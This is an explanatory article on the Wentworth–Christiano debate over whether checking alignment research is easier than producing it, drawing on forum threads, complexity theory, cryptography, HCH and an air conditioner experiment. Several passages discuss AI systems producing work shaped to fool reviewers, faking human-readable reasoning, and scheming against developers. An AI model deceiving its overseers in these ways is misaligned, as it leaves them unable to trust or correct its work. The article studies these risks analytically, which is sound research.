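# John Wentworth and Paul Christiano on whether checking alignment work is easier than doing it

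## Background and the arguments of 2022

In June 2024 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field debates. He traced most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to their different beliefs about how easy it is to verify that work is good.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Wentworth works on its theoretical foundations, looking for exact mathematical formulations of ideas, such as agency, that the field still uses imprecisely. Christiano received a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in December 2021, he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine learning systems with human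 interests.

Their disagreement matters in practice because many researchers hope to delegate alignment research to AI systems and rely on human checks to decide which work to accept. If the checks are good, people can use systems they do not fully trust, discarding the bad work and keeping the rest. But if the checks miss a flaw, people may accept a method that only looks sound and build the next, more capable system on it.

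### Verification, generation and NP

Generation here means producing a solution, such as a proof, a program or an alignment proposal. Verification, which the participants often call evaluation, means judging whether a solution that someone else produced is good. A person can believe that verification is easy, or only that it is easier than generation, or only that a flaw is easy to recognise once somebody points it out. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a task may be very hard to verify but even harder to do.

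Computer scientists have an exact version of the contrast. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if there is a fast checking algorithm V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some short piece of extra information w, called a witness, makes V(x, w) accept. "Short" and "fast" mean bounded by a polynomial in the length of x. The class P contains the questions that a fast algorithm can answer without a witness. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some questions a witness can be checked quickly, but no fast algorithm can find the answer without one.

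Factoring is the usual example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding one is practically impossible. The definition of NP guarantees a witness, meaning a proof that can be checked quickly, only when the answer is "yes". In software, a working attack is a natural witness that a program has a hole, but there is no such obvious witness that it has none. Much of the argument between Wentworth and Christiano depends on that asymmetry.

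### The thread under Leike's post

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, started the first long exchange in 2022 with *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He proposed building an AI system just trustworthy enough to speed up alignment research and help align its successors, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. He argued this partly because he found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to have a good one. A lab might sample a million ideas from a future language model and keep the best. Even a supporter of the plan warned in the comments that alignment research could be very hard to oversee, because it is hard to tell what counts as progress.

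Wentworth thought the plan missed the main problem. Optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise for it. Picking the best of a million ideas is also this kind of optimisation, because it favours whatever the reviewer responds to.

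Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the technical domain. He thought recognising good work was far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, even without formal theorem statements. In other domains, he thought, everything rests on complicated judgments and recognising good work is only slightly easier. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with a good deal of variation between strands of research. The later essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* also treats some kinds of alignment research as easier to evaluate than others.

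Wentworth agreed that domains differ in how easy checking is. He thought it was easy where a field already has robust mathematical formulations of the things it studies, which alignment does not yet have. Christiano answered that people can recognise a robust formulation much more easily than they can find one. He added that showing recognition is not trivial does not show that it is as hard as generation, a distinction the two men returned to several times.

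Wentworth then made a counting argument about all possible ten-page documents. Some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and fewer would both look good and be good. In a space with so many dimensions, he argued, each additional constraint that is not simple shrinks the set exponentially, so only a vanishingly small fraction of the proposals that look good are good. He thought giving the evaluator some assistance made little difference to the argument.

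Another commenter supplied numbers for the same picture. There are 2^10000 strings of 10,000 bits. Suppose that 2^1000 of them are coherent English, that 2^200 of those are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and that 2^100 of the promising ones are correct. A proposal drawn at random from the promising set is then correct with probability

2^100 / 2^200 = 2^-100,

or roughly one in 10^30. Each bit of selection halves the candidates, so 100 bits of selection towards truth are missing. Further selection for appearance cannot supply them, because all 2^200 proposals already look fine. The commenter thought the bits might come from somewhere else, for instance from a system that followed the working process of truth-seeking human researchers.

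One guess in the thread was that longer review would reduce the number of persuasive proposals, from 2^300 for the quick reviews inside a training loop to 2^250 if Christiano thought for a day, 2^200 for a month and 2^150 for five years. On those figures, five years of his attention would still leave 50 bits missing, or odds of about one in 10^15.

Christiano granted that fooling people is easier than doing good work when evaluations are short. When evaluations are long and equally well-informed critics point out holes, he expected doing good work to quickly become easier, though this depends on the kind of work. He also observed that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. It implies that almost everything a person writes to look like good alignment work will be persuasive and bad, which he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought people would make better estimates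 if they imagined delegating to sociopathic humans.

Wentworth answered that the count leaves out human authors' ability to look into their own thinking and trust the process as well as the output. They can also make that process visible to readers who know what to look for. Faking a whole train of thought is harder for a human than faking a conclusion, but an AI system may think so differently from people that it can produce a fake human-readable train of thought more easily than a real one.

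Christiano thought that people's skill at evaluating claims about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it themselves. He said it seemed obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation "regardless of how good you are at evaluation until you get basically perfect". Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and the discussion ended there.

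We can't use the counting argument to predict how often a trained model's proposals will be good. The fraction of possible proposals that are good equals the probability of getting a good one only if proposals are drawn uniformly at random, and no training method does that. By the commenter's own figures, coherent English makes up one part in 2^9000 of all the strings, yet language models write it constantly because they learned from human text.

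The claim in the crux depends on the same assumption of uniform sampling. Under that assumption, going from the training loop to five years of Christiano's time removes 150 of the 200 missing bits, but the remaining 50 still make the odds hopeless, so evaluation is worthless until it is nearly perfect. But if a model writes one correct proposal for every 99 plausible failures, a reviewer who accepts the correct one and catches 99% of the failures, though still some way from perfect, raises the share of correct proposals from one in a hundred to about half of those accepted.

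Wentworth's original worry about Goodhart still applies. The 99% catch rate assumes that nobody is searching for the failures this reviewer misses, but a developer who trains a model on the reviewer's approval is doing that. Where the reviewer approves of good and bad proposals alike, training on approval does not favor the good ones. Something else has to steer the model toward them, perhaps the research it learned from or a critic who can tell more of the proposals apart. One comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment* pointed out that a model trained only to predict the next word is not selected to please reviewers. That is right, but it does not apply to a model that developers go on to train against human ratings.

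Leike distinguished two versions of the claim that evaluation is easier. In the strong version, humans can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad, or at least never accept a bad one. Missing some good proposals would matter little, since a lab can use more computing power to generate more. If the strong version held, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its output, should in principle be enough to align the research system he had in mind. He thought it unlikely to hold, but was not certain of that for the first useful systems. In the weak version, humans with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He was generally optimistic about that one, and thought that assistants could uncover flaws too hard for people to find alone. Under the weak version, humans might still accept a bad proposal occasionally,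 so anyone who relies on it also has to say how much harm a mistake could do.

### Recognising good cryptosystems

Another argument in the thread for optimism, or at least against singling out AI, was that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, human researchers will not be able to convince anyone of their own good ideas either. One commenter replied that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Another expected that people would instead be convinced far too easily, because they accept informal arguments with hidden flaws. Formalizing the arguments helps little, this commenter wrote, because people still rely on an informal argument that the formal concepts match the real ones. The commenter cited the history of philosophy and of cryptography as evidence.

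A third participant flatly denied this, arguing that recognising a good cryptosystem is easier than inventing one, and that the same is true of attacks, formal definitions and arguments that a definition is inadequate. The participant granted that people often make mistakes, but said that many of the historical failures involved fairly obvious gaps, which would have prompted a search for something better if cheap AI labour had been available.

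The sceptic replied with the example of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Cryptographers spent years learning what to check a cipher for, including weakness to differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to the input affect the output. Designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring it. Nobody has proved AES secure, so in a strict sense people still do not know how to recognise a good cipher. Finding one might be trivial compared with learning to recognise one.

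The two commenters were estimating the effort of different tasks. Once a field has a catalogue of attacks, testing another design against it takes less work than inventing a good design. But compiling the catalogue took most of the effort, and that was verification work. Alignment researchers have no comparable catalogue, so they still have most of that work to do.

Researchers now use AI systems to look for attacks, which tests some of this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affected systems in production. Attacks are easier to recognise when they can be run to the end, as a comparison in the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) illustrates. The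 full attack on a weakened HAWK runs in a few hours, so its discoverers can send the code to anyone who doubts it, who can then watch it recover keys. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to confirm. A machine-checkable proof helps, but a human expert often still has to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

In a separate disclosure on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

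The age of the flaws supports Wentworth's position. Cryptographers attack each other's work for a living and are about as tough as any field's reviewers, yet systems with these weaknesses still came into general use. The companies said that trust in a cryptographic system comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it. That is a sensible practice, but failed attacks don't show that no attack exists.

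The way the flaws were found supports Christiano's position. Two groups working with AI systems separately found what earlier review had missed, and they warned the US government while the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Christiano has something similar in mind for alignment, with AI systems looking for flaws in work that people cannot fully check. The episode is weaker evidence on whether a flaw is easy to recognise once someone points it out, because outsiders cannot see how long an expert needed to confirm these. It also provides little evidence about work that an AI system has shaped to get past its reviewers, since a weakness in the underlying mathematics looks like an honest mistake.

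### The halting example

Christiano stated his general view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic. Yudkowsky seemed to argue that humans could not verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and wrote that in practical research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubted that AI systems would become superhuman at manipulating people before they became superhuman at research, since developers would train and equip them mainly for research. He suggested training systems to raise compelling objections to each other's proposals.

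Two other passages in the same list make it less clear that Christiano's outlook rests on easy verification. He said that the point about verification was not part of his central hopes or plans. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience will not force them to address the problem in time, and people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

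Wentworth disputed the general claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, also in 2022. He wrote that people who have thought a lot about P and NP come away with the intuition that verifying is easier than generating. But NP is by definition roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so what they have learned supports only the weaker claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. His counterexample was computer programs that halt (eventually stop). Writing one is trivial, but verifying that a given program halts is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly for every program.

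Several commenters objected that Wentworth's example changes the meaning of "generate" by letting the generator choose the question. In complexity theory, the generator and the verifier face the same question, and the verifier is never worse off because it can always ignore the witness and solve the problem from scratch.

One commenter offered semiprimes, the products of two primes, as a better case. Anyone can make the semiprime 10403 by multiplying the primes 101 and 103. Someone given only 10403 must search for a factor to confirm that it is a semiprime, and trying the primes in order would reach 101 on the 26th try. The checker can avoid this search by asking for 101 and 103 as a witness, since the maker already has them. A single multiplication then confirms the product, and dividing each factor by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough to confirm that it is prime. If the factors were instead two of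 Cook's 1000-digit primes, no known method could feasibly confirm the semiprime from the number alone, but checking it with the witness would still be quick.

Christiano's reply to the halting example was much the same. If he asked for a program that halts and received one whose behaviour he could not work out, he would "send it back". He compared it to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Another commenter gave a similar example: many websites refuse raw HTML from users because it is hard to verify that it is harmless, and accept only simpler formats that they can check.

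Wentworth did not think that sending back borderline cases would protect a checker against an adversary. A checker who wants a guarantee has to cover every possible input, while an opponent can search for one that fools both the checking procedure and the person who relies on it. A program that fooled both would not look borderline, so nobody would send it back. He thought everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is, because people tend to outsource the tasks that are easy to check. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. He also wrote that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure.

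Christiano conceded the point about arbitrary software, where an attacker can hide a hole in one place while the defender has to watch everywhere. But he did not accept perfection as the standard, arguing that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. For delegation to AI, he thought it enough that cheating has "a meaningful probability of being caught". Catching a fair share of bad work is enough when a mistake wastes a week and can be fixed, but it is much less reassuring when a single accepted mistake cannot be undone.

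He then applied the same comparison to checking itself. He argued that telling whether code has a security problem is extremely hard, but verifying a correct claim that it has one is quite easy, and AI systems could supply the claims. Another commenter objected that people could fix one problem after another as the AI named them and still never learn that the code does exactly what they want, which they need to know before relying on it.

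Christiano asked for a counterexample in the form of software with a vulnerability that remains really hard to verify after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is very weak evidence. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests, and at juries, whose unreliability he took as a sign that ordinary people often cannot follow a correct objection. Another commenter doubted this, since jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal standard.

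Christiano nevertheless thought the question could be tested. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise once shown. Software also provides a ground truth, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability but cannot explain it clearly can prove it by attacking the system. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look. He had not seen an attack that stayed hard to recognise without a lot of time or expertise, and said he would be interested in one.

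## Wentworth's post of June 2024 and the air conditioner test

By the end of 2022 Wentworth and Christiano agreed on what they disagreed about, but neither had persuaded the other. In a June 2024 post, Wentworth tried to show how many of their other disagreements followed from that one. He used the idea of a "delta", which he had set out two days earlier in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024).

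### What a delta is

Wentworth asks the reader to think of each person's picture of the world as a program. Learning that today is cloudy sets a weather variable to "cloudy", and other parts of the program then use that value. Suppose two people run the same program, except that one parameter is 5 in one copy and 0.3 in the other. Many variables may come out differently, so the two people may disagree about many things that seem unrelated. A delta is a small difference of this kind, in one or a few beliefs, whose consequences account for most of the disagreements. Wentworth compares it to the do() operation in Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which sets one variable directly and lets everything that depends on it change.

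Wentworth looked for his delta with Christiano by changing one belief in his own model and checking whether the results looked like Christiano's views. He said he was still thinking in his own terms and was not trying to describe Christiano's position as Christiano would. So the exercise can show that changing one belief would be enough to bring his conclusions close to Christiano's, but not that Christiano holds the changed belief.

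Christiano's phrase was that verification is easier than generation, but Wentworth's best guess was that Christiano had a stronger intuition, that verifying solutions to problems is generally easy. An alignment proposal that takes ten years to produce and three to check fits Christiano's phrase, but a lab that has to decide in six months can't check it in time. If verification is generally easy, people can usually tell whether they got what they asked for, and delegation works almost everywhere.

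### Following the belief through

Wentworth began *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* with the things in his house, such as his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He didn't notice the flaw when he chose the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to spend money on removing it. If verification were generally easy, such flaws would be rare.

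He expects the same thing to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI. They don't fully understand what they want or what to look out for, so the work will come back with important flaws they don't see. He had made this argument at length in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), which starts from a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks people who hand alignment to an AI will be in the client's position, and that their ignorance will be the main bottleneck. Most plans for automating the research try to make the AI a better expert, which leaves the people delegating to it as ignorant as before.

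His example of such a failure involves GPT-3, an early language model. Somebody asks it whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model produces text that would be likely to follow that question on the internet. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internals reports, correctly, that it is only predicting text, and their boss decides they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nobody has noticed that the answer has nothing to do with whether the action is a good idea. Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would catch this mistake, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler. Developers have since trained chat models to answer questions, which makes this exact mistake less likely. But much of that training still depends on human raters being able to tell expert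 work from confident nonsense.

Wentworth concluded that trial and error won't help a client who can't tell that anything went wrong, because the client has no reason to try again. He also concluded that anyone who hopes to outsource alignment should first learn more about it, particularly about aligning systems much smarter than people. He thought a better interface could prevent some mistakes, as when aircraft designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever so that pilots would stop confusing it with the flap lever, but somebody has to know which mistakes the design should prevent.

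Wentworth also wrote that a client who knows somewhat more is usually somewhat better off, even if they are far from expert. That brings him closer to Christiano, who had argued in 2022 that skill at evaluation helps long before it is perfect.

A reviewer of the 2023 post answered that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so even an amateur gets some benefit from an expert. The reviewer added that developers could train an AI to explain its answers, but raised two problems with this reply. Amateurs cannot test whether the training carries over to alignment research, which is the case they care about. And a reckless lab might ask its AI for a plan, receive a reckless one and follow it. The reviewer thought that outsourcing could still help people who moved one step at a time and had strong protections against deception, though nobody yet knows how to build those.

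HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idea Christiano described in 2016 that takes delegation further. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that person would answer if they had the machine too. The person can in effect consult a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on. Wentworth pictures this as an infinite bureaucracy, in which each member does a little work and passes down subquestions until they are small enough to answer at once. He thinks it adds recursion to everything that already goes wrong with delegation, and he would "run away screaming", but someone who thinks delegation basically works has no obvious reason not to repeat it.

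A small calculation shows what recursion can do. Suppose each member passes on three subquestions and the tree goes five levels down from the top. It then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 members. If each gets their part right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the whole tree is right with probability

0.99^364 ≈ 0.026,

or less than 3%. If members instead catch most of the mistakes that reach them from below, the answer can be far more reliable than that. So whether HCH works depends heavily on how well each member can check the answers they receive, and that is the original disagreement again.

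Wentworth extends this to large human organisations. He regards them as deeply dysfunctional almost everywhere, and guesses that Christiano thinks most are reasonably efficient and serve their customers reasonably well.

The last consequence concerns the speed of AI progress. Wentworth thinks most market inefficiency exists because verification is difficult, so he expects the world to be full of improvements that nobody has made. Once AI systems can develop, analyse and write numerical algorithms better than people, he expects AI algorithms to soon become several orders of magnitude more efficient, which would make progress rather sudden. Christiano expects smoother progress, which Wentworth says makes sense if users readily notice when their software libraries are bad, because few large improvements would then remain.

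This step looks weaker than the others. An algorithm's speed is among the easier things to verify, since anyone can time it against the old one. If large improvements remain to be found, a likely reason is that people have not been able to invent them. In that case, an AI that is better at inventing algorithms could bring sudden progress even if checking is easy.

Wentworth gave roughly zero probability to Christiano being basically right about verification, and called him "completely out to lunch". He also gave a significant probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he did not expect that to be the usual result. These estimates are compatible because verification could be hard in general but manageable for the alignment work that turns out to matter, or an AI could do good work that its users could not check.

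### One hose or two

Wentworth cited his 2022 dispute with Christiano over portable air conditioners as evidence about household goods. It began in April with *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Wentworth had looked for the new air conditioner with the best customer rating on Amazon. It had 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. It had a single hose, which he considered a serious flaw, but he found no review that mentioned the resulting problem.

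An air conditioner moves heat from indoor air to outdoor air. A two-hose portable unit draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it back out through the other, while the room's air circulates separately. A one-hose unit takes all its air from the room, splits it into two streams and pumps heat from one to the other. It returns the cool stream to the room and blows the hot one out of the window. Losing that air lowers the pressure in the room slightly, so replacement air leaks in through gaps in the building, and on a hot day much of it is hot. Engineers call this leakage infiltration.

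The US Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2014) describes the same effect and cites a field study by Consumer Reports in which portable units delivered only half their rated cooling. It also explains that a test that ignores infiltration may wrongly rank a one-hose unit above a two-hose unit with comparable parts, because the one-hose unit gets rid of its heat into room air, which is cooler than outdoor air.

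Wentworth claimed that one-hose units are so inefficient that buyers who understood the problem would pay for a second hose, not that the units fail to cool a room. He thought that industries in general fix the problems customers notice, and that customers do not notice more problems as time passes. Regulation, he thought, only moves the difficulty to the regulator. He concluded that slow AI progress would not make the hard part of alignment much easier, because the hard problems are the ones people fail to see.

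Christiano thought the loss was real but moderate, about 25–30% in practice. He estimated it with the formula

loss = (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside),

where each term is a temperature. Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries out heat in proportion to (exhaust − inside). An equal amount of outdoor air comes in to replace it and brings back heat in proportion to (outside − inside). The ratio is the share of the cooling that infiltration undoes. If it is 100°F outside, 70°F inside and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 30/60, or 50%. Cooling from 90°F to 80°F with the same exhaust loses only 10/50, or 20%.

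He also pointed to tests by the product review site Wirecutter, which had compared the same unit with one hose and with two and found little difference. Wentworth refused to believe the result and first guessed that the reviewers had tested in cool weather, but Christiano showed that this was wrong. It then emerged that the reviewers had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit, where warm air leaking in at the far side of the room would hardly show up.

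### The energy rating

Christiano also cited the official efficiency rating as evidence. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016) introduced a test that counts infiltration and combines results at two outdoor temperatures, 95°F and 83°F. Wentworth found that the rating assumes an indoor temperature of 80°F and gives the 83°F condition 80% of the weight. So most of the rating describes a room only 3°F cooler than the air outside, where infiltration does little harm. He doubted that people would set up a portable unit for such a small difference. He also found comments from the rulemaking suggesting that manufacturers feared one-hose units might not survive in the market if the rating counted infiltration in full.

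The average temperature difference in the rating is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4°F. With exhaust at 130°F, Christiano's formula gives a loss of 5.4/50, or about 11%. He found that one-hose units were rated about 10–15% lower than similar two-hose units. He agreed that the rating was too generous and thought 10°F was a more realistic difference, but estimated that the error was less than a factor of two.

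Christiano pointed out that the department had noticed infiltration, since it wrote the effect into the test, so any fault in the weights did not come from a regulator missing the problem. Wentworth accepted that experts would find the flaw obvious. He meant the example to show what a typical buyer misses, and he inferred that experts also miss problems on harder questions.

### The experiment

They decided to test it. In *Preregistration*, posted on 21 April 2022, Wentworth said that he would add a second hose, made of cardboard, to a one-hose unit he already owned. He had bought the unit in 2019 without knowing that one-hose units existed. He would run it with one hose and with two in a bedroom of about 250 square feet, each time until the temperature settled, and compare the differences between outdoor and indoor temperature.

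Wentworth was 80% confident that the difference would be at least 50% greater with two hoses, and he raised that to about 90% after finding the problem with the rating. His median guess was 100% greater. Christiano predicted 33–43%, based on his estimate that one hose wastes 25–30% of the cooling. If it wastes 25%, two hoses give 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as much cooling, and if it wastes 30%, they give 1.43 times as much.

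Both men were wrong on the measure they had agreed on. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that the second hose increased the temperature difference by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with the fan on high. But with the air conditioner off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside. Probably either cooler neighbouring rooms were keeping it cool or it was warming up very slowly, so the air conditioner did not cause most of the difference he had planned to measure.

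He therefore did a second analysis that he had not registered, and told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. He compared the indoor temperature in each test with the indoor temperature when the unit was off. On high fan, two hoses now did about twice as well as one. One reader objected that he had run the test with the unit off in the evening, when it was cooler outside. The reader started instead from the differences between outdoor and indoor temperature and subtracted the 13.1°F from each. Wentworth agreed that the problem was real, though he did not think it made the tests useless. The three methods give very different answers from the same high-fan data:

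| Measure, fan on high | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor minus indoor temperature (preregistered) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| The same, minus the 13.1°F difference with the unit off (reader) | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Indoor temperature below that with the unit off (Wentworth) | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

On low fan, the reader's method gives a gain of only about 28%. Another reader fitted a simple model of how the room gains heat and again got roughly a factor of two. Wentworth's tests each lasted about an hour or less. Someone who had done building energy research said that each should have run for longer than a building takes to respond to a change in temperature, which is about a day.

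Christiano's formula did not settle the matter either. The exhaust was only 98–100°F, far below the 130°F he had assumed. With the measured temperatures, his formula predicted a gain of 75–180%, which was consistent with Wentworth's guess. But a commenter who had worked on energy efficiency pointed out that both men had missed an effect of lower pressure in a house. It pulls more air in but also reduces the amount that leaks out, so the extra infiltration may be only about half of the exhaust flow. The commenter also noted that the incoming air is often humid, and that drying it takes energy.

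For cooling from 85°F to 70°F, Christiano's original formula gives a loss of 15/60, or 25%. Exhaust at 100°F doubles that to 50%, and halving the infiltration brings it back to 25%. He estimated that humidity multiplies the loss by about 1.5, to roughly 38%. He settled on about 40% as the best estimate on paper and called the effect "too hard to measure" in Wentworth's setup. With a 40% loss, two hoses give about 67% more cooling than one. That is above Christiano's predicted range and Wentworth's 50% threshold, but well short of the doubling Wentworth thought most likely.

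### Whether buyers would want the second hose

The experiment did not test the part of Wentworth's claim about what buyers would choose. He found replacement hoses for about $20, compared with $300–500 for the whole unit, and thought the second hose would obviously be worth buying unless it improved performance by well under 30%.

Several people with engineering experience thought he had left out most of the cost. A larger box can push a product into a more expensive shipping category. A two-hose unit also needs a second fan, more internal ducting and room in the window for an intake, and it makes more noise. One commenter knew about two-hose units but had bought a one-hose unit because it was cheaper and had only one hose to reconnect each time they moved it. Another checked a large Dutch retailer, found that only 3 of 694 models had two hoses, and thought this reasonable in a country where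 people need cooling a few days a year.

Wentworth replied that a manufacturer could ship the hose separately, and that even $40 would not change his conclusion. A commenter who had worked on federal efficiency rules agreed with him. If a second hose adds $30 to a $200 unit and 25% to its cooling, the price rises by 15% and buyers get more cooling per dollar. They could choose a smaller two-hose unit and save money even if they didn't care about electricity.

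These arguments leave the question open, because the low share of two-hose units fits both explanations. Buyers who don't know about infiltration would choose a one-hose unit, and so would buyers who know about it but prefer convenience. A retailer could test the two explanations by telling some shoppers about infiltration and not others, then comparing what they buy.

### What one air conditioner can show

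A single product is weak evidence of how common hidden flaws are, and Wentworth acknowledged that he had cherry-picked this one. He argued that such flaws can't be very rare, or he would not have found an example, but somebody who looks through enough products will find one even if they are rare. He had planned to treat failure as more informative than success, since failure on an example he had chosen himself would count against his worldview. The test lost most of that value because its measure was faulty. He became somewhat more inclined to think that a metric chosen in advance will fail to measure what people want, and he still thought hidden flaws were common. He also noted that he might be avoiding evidence against that belief. Christiano thought the episode had little bearing on alignment.

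The air conditioner case counts against the idea that verification is generally easy. Two technically skilled people were arguing about a household appliance that one of them owned and that nobody had designed to fool them in particular. They had professional reviews, a government rating and a thermometer, and still could not say whether the second hose adds a fifth to the cooling or doubles it. The case is compatible with verification being easier than generation, since designing and building an air conditioner would have taken them far longer.

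Christiano thought he could have found the point about infiltration in a few hours, but he expected to miss similar points about AI even after hundreds of hours of thought. He connected this with his view that verification is easier than generation, since he had missed the point himself but could see it was right once somebody explained it. The explanation was in a very long comment thread, though, and he remarked that the one commenter who knew the subject had received a single upvote.

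## The replies to the post and Wentworth's answers

Christiano did not reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. One commenter said this was because Christiano had gone to work for the US government and withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety to avoid bad publicity and conflicts of interest. The commenter warned that his published writing was therefore well behind his current beliefs. That left other people to say whether Wentworth had described his views correctly.

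### Whether Christiano thinks verification is easy

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubted that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy or delegation fundamentally viable. Xu gave the example of hiring, which he said Christiano is good at because he recognises how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at their job.

That fits Christiano's 2022 view, which put alignment in the middle between fields where good work is easy to recognise and fields where it is not. Xu's example counts against Wentworth's guess that Christiano finds verification easy in general. An employer who distrusts interviews can still hire people, for instance by starting them on small tasks, so willingness to delegate is poor evidence that someone thinks checking is easy.

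Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the post had changed the claim. He and Christiano say that verification is easier than generation, but Wentworth had argued against the claim that verification is easy. Shah said that flaws he had missed in his refrigerator would matter to him only if Wentworth also thought that building a better one from scratch was easier than noticing them. He conceded that he and Christiano might be fooling themselves about where their intuitions come from. But when he went through the consequences Wentworth had drawn, he found that few of his own views depended on verification being easy. For example, he thinks well of large organisations because he sees that they often do better than small ones, despite their obvious problems. He also thought human bureaucracies were too different from AI ones for people to learn much about HCH from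 them.

Another commenter found that whether checking is easier than doing varies even within a single software project. If a colleague walks over and writes the next step of the commenter's code, the commenter gets lost and would rather have done it alone. If the colleague builds a whole feature, reviewing it is much faster than writing it. But judging whether it was the right feature to build requires knowing the full plan, and the commenter would rather decide the company's direction than check someone else's decision. Alignment research probably varies in a similar way. A reviewer can rerun an experiment's code more easily than write it, but may have no quick way to tell whether the results apply to a much more capable system.

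### AI systems twice and four times as smart

Shah's own case for delegating safety work to AI assumes that people cannot change the pace of AI development, that capability does not jump too abruptly, and that each increase brings new problems. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as they are and must now align successors four times as smart. If the first systems are misaligned, more research by humans alone is unlikely to save people, so they lose little by delegating the work, even if the systems then act against them. If the first systems are aligned, using them for the research surely improves people's odds.

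Some invented figures show how far this goes. Say that, if the first systems are misaligned, humans working alone align the successors 5% of the time, and humans who delegate manage it 2% of the time. If the first systems are aligned, the figures are 20% and 60%. When both cases are equally likely, delegation succeeds

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 31%

of the time, against 12.5% for humans alone. Delegation stays ahead until the chance that the first systems are aligned falls below about 7%. At that point, though, either choice fails about 94% of the time. The argument can show that delegating is the better bet without showing that it is a good one.

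It also leaves out the possibility that the first systems sincerely try to help but still produce alignment research with errors that neither they nor their reviewers notice. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats the absence of scheming, meaning covert plotting against the developers, as only one of the conditions that must hold before people hand such work over to AIs. Shah knows about this risk. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compared using AI for safety work to hiring capable people, and one danger he listed was that an employee's work might look good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. He thought that such risks were more severe with AI but that they didn't change his overall approach.

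How much harm the bad research does depends on whether anyone can still delay the next AI system. If its date is fixed, as Shah assumes, people who reject the research may have nothing better to use. But a developer that chooses when to train the system can be falsely reassured by the research and train it too early. Shah granted that the difficulty of verification matters for whether to work on slowing AI down, though he did not think this central. It seems more central than he allowed for anyone who can influence the pace of development.

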